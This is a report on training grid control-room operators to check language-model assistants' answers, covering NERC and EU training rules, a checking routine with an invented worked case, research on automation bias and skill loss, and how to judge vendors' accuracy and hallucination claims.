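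For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026), Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos observed operators at TenneT, which uses GridOptions, an optimisation tool that suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines within the next 24 hours. They say the tool reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance by showing evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation. The design is sensible, but the study was meant to develop new interfaces and didn't measure how often operators accept a bad option. It did show that operators have less time to decide, and therefore to check, as an event approaches.

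The medical results apply best to tasks in which an operator reads plausible text and has no quick way to check it, such as interpreting an outage request or a summary of alarms. They apply less well to line loadings and voltages, because an operator can check these in seconds by running a power flow, while a doctor in an experiment usually can't order another scan. The operator will run that check only if she suspects an error or the procedure requires it.

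Aviation is closer to grid operation in other ways. Pilots and grid operators both monitor equipment for long periods in which little goes wrong, then have to act quickly while handling several tasks at once. The doctors in the experiments dealt with one case at a time, so they may have had fewer distractions than an operator during a storm. But most aviation research concerns instruments and alarms with a fixed set of outputs, which can't give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as an assistant can.

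Slides published by NASA summarise a broader finding from automation research that the more of a task a machine performs, the more it helps when it works and the more trouble it causes when it fails. A redispatch plan with a yes-or-no prompt, as in the SEA-IT example, saves much more time than a procedure lookup, but an operator may press "yes" without looking at any of the evidence that could expose a mistake.

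## How should operators be trained to check outputs?

Operators should learn to check an assistant's answers against outside sources, in a fixed order, and not to use the assistant when they have no time for these checks. They should also practise on answers with planted errors and regularly work without the assistant. Experiments in other fields support parts of this advice, but nobody appears to have tested it on grid operators who use a language model. As of late 2026, no training standard for grid operators in North America or Europe appears to cover such assistants.

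### What existing training covers

In North America, the people who run the high-voltage grid in real time must pass a NERC exam and keep their certificate through continuing education. The exam outlines listed in NERC's *One-Stop Shop (System Operators Certification and Credential Maintenance Program)* date from June 2023, when utilities had barely begun to build language-model assistants, so the exams are unlikely to test operators on using them.

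NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* standard (PER-005-2) governs training within each company. The company must list the real-time tasks that affect reliability, review the list every calendar year and train its operators on those tasks. It must verify at least once that each operator can perform their assigned tasks. If it adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that its operators can perform it. Support staff, such as the engineers who coordinate the next day's outages, must learn how their work affects the listed tasks.

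None of the standard's six requirements mentions AI. A company could apply the standard to an assistant by adding a task such as "check the assistant's advice before switching" and, as the accompanying guidance suggests, setting how quickly and accurately operators must do it. But the requirements don't make clear whether a new assistant changes an existing task. Even if it does, the company could have about 180 days before it must show that its operators can check the answers, and a control room that asks 100 questions a day would ask about 18,000 in that time.

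PER-005-2 also requires emergency training on a simulator for companies that control equipment subject to the most critical operating limits, where violating a limit could spread outages across a wide area. Bose, Podmore and Spanel describe simulation as one part of the systematic approach to training that the standard requires. The simulator requirement sets no minimum number of hours and does not specify which tools must be working during a drill, so a company could run some drills with the assistant and some without it, and count both toward the requirement.

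The only requirement in a second standard, PER-006-1, is that companies operating power stations train certain staff on the protection systems that affect their plants. NERC's *Specific Training for Personnel* requires them to keep the evidence for the current year and the three before it. Dahlgren's *PER-006 and You* explains that the standard replaced a duty to be "familiar" with the purpose and limitations of protection systems, wording that many in the industry considered too vague about who needed training and how an auditor could measure it. A future rule that operators must be familiar with an assistant's limitations would have the same weakness. A rule that operators must find a stated share of planted errors would be easier to audit.

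In the European Union, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, Article 58* (2017) similarly requires each transmission operator to run an initial programme that leads to certification and a rolling programme of continuous training. The programmes must cover the systems that employees use on the job, which could include an assistant, though the regulation predates language-model assistants. Employees may not work unsupervised in the control room until they are certified for the tasks concerned. ACER (2022), the EU agency for energy regulators, has separate training rules for the staff of regional coordination centres, but not for transmission operators' own staff.

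According to the regulation's official text on EUR-Lex, regional coordinators issue recommendations, but each transmission operator decides whether to follow them and remains responsible for the security of its area. The same would presumably apply to an assistant's advice.

The EU's AI Act, which is not specific to the grid, comes closest to requiring AI training for operators. Organisations that use a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people who have the necessary competence and training and can stay aware of automation bias. Safety components in electricity supply count as high-risk. But these duties do not yet apply, and they may not cover an assistant that only looks up procedures. NERC's 2024 white paper and the guidance from CISA and its partners are advisory. The CISA guidance urges owners of critical infrastructure to educate their staff about AI's risks.

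### A checking routine

The routine below is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. Each step targets a kind of error that language models have made in tests or could easily make in a control room.

1. **Test the question's premise.** The operator lists what her question takes for granted, such as "the repairs are finished", and confirms it from the log or by phone. A model may accept a false premise and build a sensible answer on it.
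2. **Confirm the network state and time.** She finds out which measurements, outages and demand the answer assumes. An answer that was right at 14:00 may be wrong at 18:00.
3. **Open the cited procedure and read the clause.** She checks the revision against the company's register of current documents, then reads the clause's conditions and exceptions. A genuine quotation can come from a procedure that no longer applies.
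4. **Recompute any number with the approved tool.** She sets up the case herself, because rerunning the assistant's case would repeat any mistake in it, such as the loss of the wrong line.
5. **Compare the result with the operating limits.** She takes the limits from the energy management system, not from the assistant's answer.
6. **Ask what the answer left out.** She compares it with the full alarm list, the outage schedule and the contingency list. The assistant's own reply to "Did you miss anything?" is only more generated text.
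7. **Stop using the assistant when time is short.** If the checks would take longer than the grid allows, she works from the current procedure and the conventional tools.

Operators would not have time to apply the whole routine to every answer. If each check takes ten minutes and they ask 50 questions in a 12-hour shift, checking would take more than eight hours. It makes sense to reserve the full routine for answers that would change the network or an operating plan. For a simple procedure lookup, checking the premise and the cited clause is usually enough.

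The last step conflicts with one of the main arguments for these assistants. Kroposki says operators most need assistance during emergencies, and his mock-up of the alarm tool SEA-IT warns of a possible energy emergency and offers the relevant NERC procedure, EOP-011. That could save the operator a search through the manuals. But NERC has revised EOP-011 several times, so she would still have to check that the version shown was current. A utility could partly resolve this conflict by checking the assistant's emergency material in advance, for example by limiting that material to a few approved procedures and showing the original pages without a summary.

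### A worked case

This invented case uses the three-line network described earlier, in which lines A, B and C supply a city and line C has twice the reactance of the others. At 16:40 on a July day, line A is out for repairs and the city draws 210 MW, with 140 MW on line B and 70 MW on line C. Demand should rise steadily to 255 MW by 18:00, which would put 170 MW on line B, 10 MW above its summer limit. The operator also needs to hurry because losing line B now would put all 210 MW on line C, which can carry only 160 MW.

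She asks, "Repairs on line A are finished. Can I close it before the evening peak?" The assistant replies that she can close it now under section 4 of Procedure 12, revision 3. It adds that line B will then carry 84 MW, rising to 105 MW if line A is lost again, well within its limit of 175 MW.

| Step | What the operator finds |
|---|---|
| Premise | One of the two repair crews has not yet released the line. |
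| State and time | The assistant used the present demand of 210 MW, but she asked about the evening peak, when it will be 255 MW. |
| Procedure | Revision 5 has replaced revision 3. It allows closing only if the voltage angle across the open breaker is 10° or less. |
| Numbers | At the peak, losing line A again would put 170 MW on line B. The assistant's 105 MW is the loading after the loss of line C at present demand. |
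| Limits | The 175 MW limit applies in winter. The summer limit is 160 MW, so 170 MW would breach it. |
| Omissions | Line C is due to go out for maintenance at 18:00. If line A or B then failed, the other would have to carry all 255 MW. |
| Time | The angle is 8.9° now and will pass 10° at about 17:28, so there is time for the checks. |

The new angle rule matters because closing a breaker across a large angle sends a surge of power through the line and can jolt nearby generators. The angle grows as line B carries more power, so waiting for the peak would make line A harder to reconnect.

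The second crew releases the line at 16:55. The operator then closes it under revision 5, postpones the work on line C and arranges for generators inside the city to supply 15 MW at the peak. This leaves only 240 MW for the lines to bring in, and if line A or B were lost, the other would carry exactly 160 MW.

The assistant's main recommendation, to close line A, was right in the end, but following it at 16:40 could have killed someone in the repair crew. Control rooms have separate clearance rules to prevent this, and no assistant should replace them. The case also shows why operators need to do all the steps. An operator who recomputed the loading but trusted the assistant's limit would have compared 170 MW with 175 MW and found no problem.

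If line B had failed before she asked, line C would be carrying 210 MW, and she might have only minutes to bring it below 160 MW. She should then follow the current emergency procedure and order at least 50 MW from generators in the city, without consulting the assistant.

### Which training and prompts improve checking?

People check an automated aid more carefully if they have seen it fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, the aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail. The first group later checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's advice, though still not all of it. Participants who acted on a wrong diagnosis also tended to check the least. This is good evidence for deliberately including errors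 in training, but the experiment was too small to show how many wrong actions such training would prevent.

Instruction alone may help less. Doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on AI, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a larger drop.

Utilities should include long runs of correct answers in drills with planted errors, although this makes the drills slower, because operators may miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading an assistant's answer is a different task, but if the same effect occurs, a drill in which half the answers are wrong will make operators look better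 at checking than they are at work.

Airport security works around this by using software that adds fake images of weapons to real luggage scans during ordinary shifts. A control room could similarly plant errors in answers about past events, or in a simulator that runs beside the live system. Planting errors in live switching advice would be unsafe because an operator might act on them.

A utility also needs many planted errors to measure how well its operators check. If an operator catches all ten errors in a drill, her true catch rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is above 90%, she would have to catch 29 out of 29. Most utilities would do better to pool a whole team's results and use individual results only for feedback.

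Another approach is to have operators decide before they see the assistant's advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who first recorded their own findings were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task. Deciding first therefore reduces the influence of bad advice, but also of some good advice. That trade-off seems reasonable for switching and redispatch, where a wrong action can do great harm, but deciding first would be pointless when looking up a phone number or a form.

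*To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), compared designs that force people to think with designs that explain the AI's advice. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. The designs that forced thinking made them decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked them least, and most of the benefit went to those who enjoy demanding mental work. Operators may therefore resent a forced check even if it works, and managers who judge an assistant by user satisfaction could remove that check.

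The traffic-light ratings and benchmark scores described earlier helped doctors, but the ratings came from other models, so they can't replace a power flow calculation.

These results suggest changing the yes-or-no prompts in Kroposki's mock-up. Before an operator can accept a redispatch, the software could require her to enter the most heavily loaded line, its loading after the worst outage and its current limit, all from the energy management system. This would take well under a minute if the contingency results were already on screen. Nobody appears to have tested such a prompt in a control room. Operators might learn to copy the numbers without thinking, so a utility should test the prompt with planted errors before relying on it.

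### Loss of skill and practice without the assistant

To check an assistant, an operator needs largely the same skills she would need to work without it. If she no longer has a rough sense of how much power should move to line B when line A fails, a wrong figure from the assistant will not look wrong to her.

A study of colonoscopy suggests that experienced professionals can lose skill quickly. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared only examinations that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The detection rate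 fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so the fall may have other causes, such as differences between the patients or a heavier workload. Finding an adenoma is also a visual skill, while a grid operator mostly reasons about numbers, procedures and the state of a network. The study is a strong reason to look for skill loss in control rooms, but we can't use it to predict how large the loss would be.

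Evidence from aviation is closer to an operator's work. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. An operator working without an assistant must likewise keep track of the network, choose the next study and notice bad data.

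Some loss of skill is harmless. For example, operators don't need to solve a full power flow by hand. But they do need to be able to work without a language-model assistant to find the current procedure, interpret the raw alarm list, set up a contingency study and judge whether its result is plausible. The assistant may be unavailable in the same storm that makes their decisions urgent, for instance if a communications link fails, and the checking routine requires them to stop using it when time is short.

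The US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to give pilots regular opportunities to fly by hand. A utility could similarly switch off the assistant in some simulator drills and on some quiet shifts. This need not add much training time for a company like PJM, whose operators already train for eight weeks a year. Quiet shifts alone would not be enough, because operators also need practice handling a flood of alarms without the assistant.

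No experiment shows how often grid operators need to practice working without an assistant. A utility could find out by timing and scoring its operators on a set of simulator cases before it introduces an assistant, then repeating comparable cases without the assistant every six months. Without the first test, it would have no record of how well the operators worked before they had the assistant. If scores fall, the utility can increase the practice or limit the assistant's use.

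## What evidence should stand behind a claim of accuracy or predictability?

A vendor that calls an assistant accurate should be able to show results from a test on work like the buyer's. The vendor should say who wrote and graded the questions, how many there were, and which version of the product answered them. To support a claim of predictability, it should also show results from repeated runs of the same questions. Without these details, a percentage can badly mislead. One company in another industry advertised 98% accuracy for a product that scored 53% in independent testing.

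### How to read "99% accurate"

In the earlier example of outage requests, 700 arrive in a day and seven contain a real conflict. A program that never flagged anything would be right about the other 693, so its vendor could truthfully call it 99% accurate.

A single test can also produce several headline figures. Suppose an assistant receives 500 questions, answers 470 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 20. It has correctly answered 94% of all the questions and 98% of those it attempted. If only one wrong answer could have endangered the network, the vendor might advertise "99.8% free of serious errors". If the testers ask every question five times and the assistant gets 440 right all five times, the figure is 88%. All four figures are correct, but the last is the most useful to operators who will ask similar questions on many shifts.

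| What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which task? | An assistant that gets 99% of procedure lookups right may still fail most network studies. |
| Whose questions? | If the vendor wrote them from the indexed documents, every question has an answer there. Some of the operators' questions will not. |
| What format? | The models in EPRI's test scored over 20 points lower on open-ended questions than on multiple choice. |
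| Who graded the answers? | If an assistant is right 90% of the time and the grader passes half of its wrong answers, it scores 95%. |
| How many questions? | With 99 right out of 100, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%. |
| Which version and tools? | The vendor may have tested a larger model, or one connected to software that the buyer does not have. |
| Which errors count? | An alarm summary can be true in every sentence and still omit the most important alarm. |

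A claim that a product is "predictable" needs the same scrutiny, because the vendor may mean that the product repeats its answers, that its errors occur on known types of question, or that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Each meaning needs its own test. The vendor should also publish how accurate the repeated answers are, since a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Knuckey warned in RTO Insider that unless the industry soon defines "reliable AI", it risks bringing random behaviour into systems designed to be deterministic.

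"Hallucination-free" might mean that an assistant never cites a document that doesn't exist, or that it never makes a statement its sources don't support. A product could meet the first standard and fail the second. Testing can put an upper bound on the rate of either error, using the 3/n rule, but can't prove that the rate is zero. A vendor can make a firmer promise about what ordinary software enforces, such as every link opening a real page in the utility's document store. EPRI's claim that aLLarMa eliminates hallucinations would be easier to check if it covered only invented alarm records.

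### Claims for products used on the grid

OATI's *AI for grid operators*, the product page for AI Genie, has the heading "Proven in the control room". The page supports this with a CAISO employee's description of the product as "a game-changer", a statement that workflows have shrunk "from weeks to minutes", and an executive's welcome for the pilot programme. OATI's *What is energy-native AI?* claims "improved accuracy" and describes such AI as something an operator "can actually rely on during a grid event". A satisfied customer is good evidence that a product is useful, and daily use at CAISO counts for more than a sales demonstration, but neither gives an error rate.

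Khuhro of OATI illustrates AI Genie's advantage over a general chatbot with the question "Which outages impact COI?" A general chatbot might take COI to mean a certificate of insurance, whereas AI Genie recognises it as the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission path. The example shows why specialist vocabulary matters, but it is a single question chosen by the vendor, and recognising an abbreviation doesn't show that the resulting list of outages is complete.

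CAISO is well placed to supply the missing figures because its analysts already spend about 40 hours reviewing each day's outages. If they recorded which of Genie's flags they accepted and which problems they found in unflagged requests, CAISO could count Genie's false alarms and misses.

Argonne National Laboratory has published more evidence for GridMind, its research system. *GridMind*, an article for general readers, reports that the system "consistently produced correct results". It quotes Kibaek Kim, one of the developers, as saying that all numerical results and recommendations come from trusted tools and that the system verifies them before the user receives them.

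*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) reports a 100% success rate on a 118-bus test network with every language model tested. The task was to find the cheapest generation schedule that keeps the network within its limits. A conventional solver does this calculation whichever language model is in use, so the score mainly shows that the models called the solver correctly. That is useful to know, because models in other tests often called functions that didn't exist. But the result covers only one well-known network, and how much a perfect score proves depends on the number of trials.

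Kim's statement about recommendations seems too broad. According to Jin and colleagues, the language model itself ranks the most critical lines, weighing overloads, voltages and lost demand together instead of applying a fixed formula. The solver supplies the numbers, but nothing in that process verifies the ranking. The paper is also more cautious than the article, calling GridMind an early prototype and mentioning that the system logs "occasional factual slips".

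ThinkLabs AI (2026) claims "greater than 99.7% accuracy on grid power flow". Its product is a model trained to imitate power-flow simulators at much higher speed, not a language-model assistant. Josh Wong, the chief executive, told VentureBeat that the figure is an average over planning studies that cover every hour of three to ten years. The company checks the results against the simulators the model learned from. For the most critical uses, a conventional simulation makes the final calculation.

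Wong's explanation makes the task and the reference clear, but the percentage could still mean two different things. If the calculated flows differ from the simulator's by 0.3% on average, the typical error on a line carrying 160 MW is about half a megawatt. If 0.3% of the hourly results are wrong, the results for a line could be wrong for about 26 hours a year, possibly at peak demand, when the line is closest to its limit. A buyer should therefore ask for the largest error near an operating limit as well as the average. Agreement with a simulator also doesn't guarantee agreement with the real network, and Wong considers poor data a bigger constraint than the model.

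The unit being scored matters just as much when the output is text. iFactory's *Generative AI for Power Plant Analytics Procedures* advertises a 94% "first-draft accuracy rate" for documents at power plants. This could mean that 94% of drafts contain no mistakes, which would leave a reviewer little to correct. It could also mean that 94% of individual steps are right, in which case a 20-step procedure would have only a 29% chance of being free of mistakes, assuming errors are independent.

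### Claims that outsiders investigated

The best-known investigations come from medicine, text detection and legal research, so their figures say nothing about how often a grid assistant is wrong.

| Product | Claim | Outside finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces, summaries of patient records | Severe hallucinations in under 1 in 100,000 | "Likely inaccurate", with no measured rate |
| Workado, detection of AI-written text | 98% accurate | 53% accurate |
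| Lexis+ AI, legal research | "Hallucination-free" linked citations | Hallucinations in about 17% of answers |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Avoids hallucinations by using trusted content | Hallucinations in about 33% of answers |

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. Healthcare Dive reports that it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which are the same number. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating it would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. At five minutes per summary, a doctor would need 25,000 hours to check them all, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Software could do the screening, but the claim would then depend on how many errors the software missed.

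In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found Pieces' figures "likely inaccurate" and that they may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. The five-year settlement involved no payment, but Pieces agreed to explain what such a figure means and how it was calculated whenever it advertises one. The law firm Kelley Drye suggests that businesses turn the settlement's terms into questions for assessing other vendors' AI tools.

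Workado advertised 98% accuracy for a product that judges whether a person or an AI program wrote a text. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the product's measured accuracy on general-purpose content was 53%, "no better than a coin toss". The FTC also alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively, although Workado's customers submitted marketing text. Even an accuracy figure that was true for academic writing would have misled those customers. A utility would face the same problem if a vendor tested an assistant on textbook questions and sold it for outage reviews.

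The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis of the proposed settlement, describes the 53% figure as accuracy on non-academic text generated by AI. If the figure covers only AI-written text, it doesn't measure how often the detector mislabeled human writing as AI-generated. A detector that caught 53% of AI-written texts and never mislabeled human writing would be right 76.5% of the time on an even mix of the two, well above the 50% expected from guessing but far below 98%.

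The legal tools are closest to a grid assistant that looks up procedures, because they also combine a language model with retrieval. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. A promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations can be literally true if every link opens a real case, even when the answer misdescribes what the court decided. The tools still did better than GPT-4 without retrieval. The products have changed since the 2024 tests, so the measured hallucination rates can't be assumed to hold for current versions.

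### What the law requires

US law requires an advertiser to have evidence before making a claim. The FTC accused Workado of making a claim that was false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time". A company that advertises 98% accuracy without evidence can therefore break the law even if a later test confirms the figure. The rule usually doesn't cover general praise such as "game-changer", because nobody can measure it.

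The FTC later finalized its order against Workado. The order bars the company from making claims about how well its AI detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time, and requires the company to keep that evidence. The proposed order also required the company to describe the evidence on the product's web page within a day of any such claim. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

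The order binds only Workado and sets no minimum number of test questions. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably involve information about how the company trained and tested the model. The order does require evidence to be sufficient in quantity, quality and "timeliness". By that standard, a vendor would have trouble defending an accuracy figure measured on a version it no longer sells.

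In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy. These duties apply from December 2027 to a group of systems that includes safety components in the supply of electricity. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for these systems.

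An assistant that only finds procedures would probably not count as a safety component, because its purpose is to provide information. One that recommends which customers to disconnect to prevent a wider blackout is more likely to count. Until the legal position is clear, a European utility can require the same disclosures in its contract.

New York's Public Service Commission has opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI, beginning with an inventory. Its order of 17 September 2026 gives electric, gas and water utilities 60 days, until mid-November, to list all their AI uses and disclose their policies for them. The commission will compare those policies with accepted frameworks for AI governance. Its concerns include hallucinations and "functional brittleness". Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls the inquiry an audit in a headline, but the commission has not yet tested any product.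 The inventory won't reveal an assistant's error rate, but the commission can use it to identify which systems to request error rates for.

### A model claim

The claim below uses an invented product and the 500-question example from earlier.

> In May 2026, version 4.2 of the assistant answered questions about one utility's operating procedures, using those in force on 1 May and no live network data. An outside engineer randomly chose 500 questions that operators had asked in the past year and that the procedures answer, with no more than one per clause. Two senior operators graded the answers independently of the vendor. On the first attempt, the assistant answered 470 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declined 20. Of the answers it gave, 2.1% were wrong, and the true error rate is below 3.5% at 95% confidence. One wrong answer could have led to a breach of an operating limit.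 On 100 further questions that the procedures do not answer, the assistant declined 92 and gave unsupported answers to eight. The engineer asked each of the 500 questions five times over two weeks, in the same words. The assistant reached the same conclusion every time on 456 of them. It was right every time on 440, wrong every time on four, and declined every time on 12. The test did not cover emergencies, network studies or reworded questions, or measure how many errors operators notice. The results apply only to version 4.2 with the model, instructions, search software and documents used in the test.

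An advertisement could shorten this to "right on 94% of 500 procedure questions in an independent test" and link to the full version, which a utility can use to estimate how often errors will occur. If operators ask 50 similar questions per shift, they will get about one wrong answer per shift and a dangerous one about every ten shifts. But because the test found only one dangerous answer, the true rate could be as high as one every two shifts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how reliably operators open the cited page.

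### Tests before and after purchase

Before buying, a utility should ask for the questions, graded answers and product version behind the vendor's figure. If the vendor considers them confidential, the utility's engineers can read them under a non-disclosure agreement. A vendor that refuses even this gives the utility no way to check the claim.

The utility should then run its own test with about 300 lookups the vendor has never seen, enough to show an error rate below 1% if every answer is right. It should score unanswerable questions, false premises and superseded procedures separately, and repeat a sample of the questions on different days, as phrased by several operators. EPRI plans pilots at its member utilities to measure assistants' accuracy and operational impact, which could help utilities without the staff to run a large test.

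A tool that reviews outage requests should first run alongside the existing process, with reviewers unable to see its flags. At 700 requests a day, seven of them with real conflicts, the trial would cover about 300 conflicts in 43 days. If the tool caught them all, its miss rate would be below 1%. Checking only the requests it flagged would never reveal a miss. The reviewers may overlook some conflicts, so the utility should also count any conflicts discovered closer to the outage.

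The final trial before purchase should include operators and planted errors, as the training drills described earlier do. The utility should set the pass mark for each task before it sees the results. Otherwise it may be tempted to accept whatever score its preferred product achieves.

After installation, the utility should repeat the test on its own equipment. The contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, documents or tools, and to keep the old version available until the new one has passed the test. The utility should keep some test questions secret and change them regularly, because the vendor of a hosted product could get copies of the rest from the product's logs.

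Routine checks also need a rule for when to suspend the assistant. Suppose the accepted error rate on lookups is 2%, and engineers grade 100 randomly chosen answers each month. They could suspend the assistant if they find six or more errors in a month. If the error rate were still 2%, this would happen in fewer than 2% of months. If it had risen to 8%, they would have about an 82% chance of suspending the assistant in the first month. For network studies, a single false-safe conclusion should be enough to suspend the assistant until engineers have found the cause.
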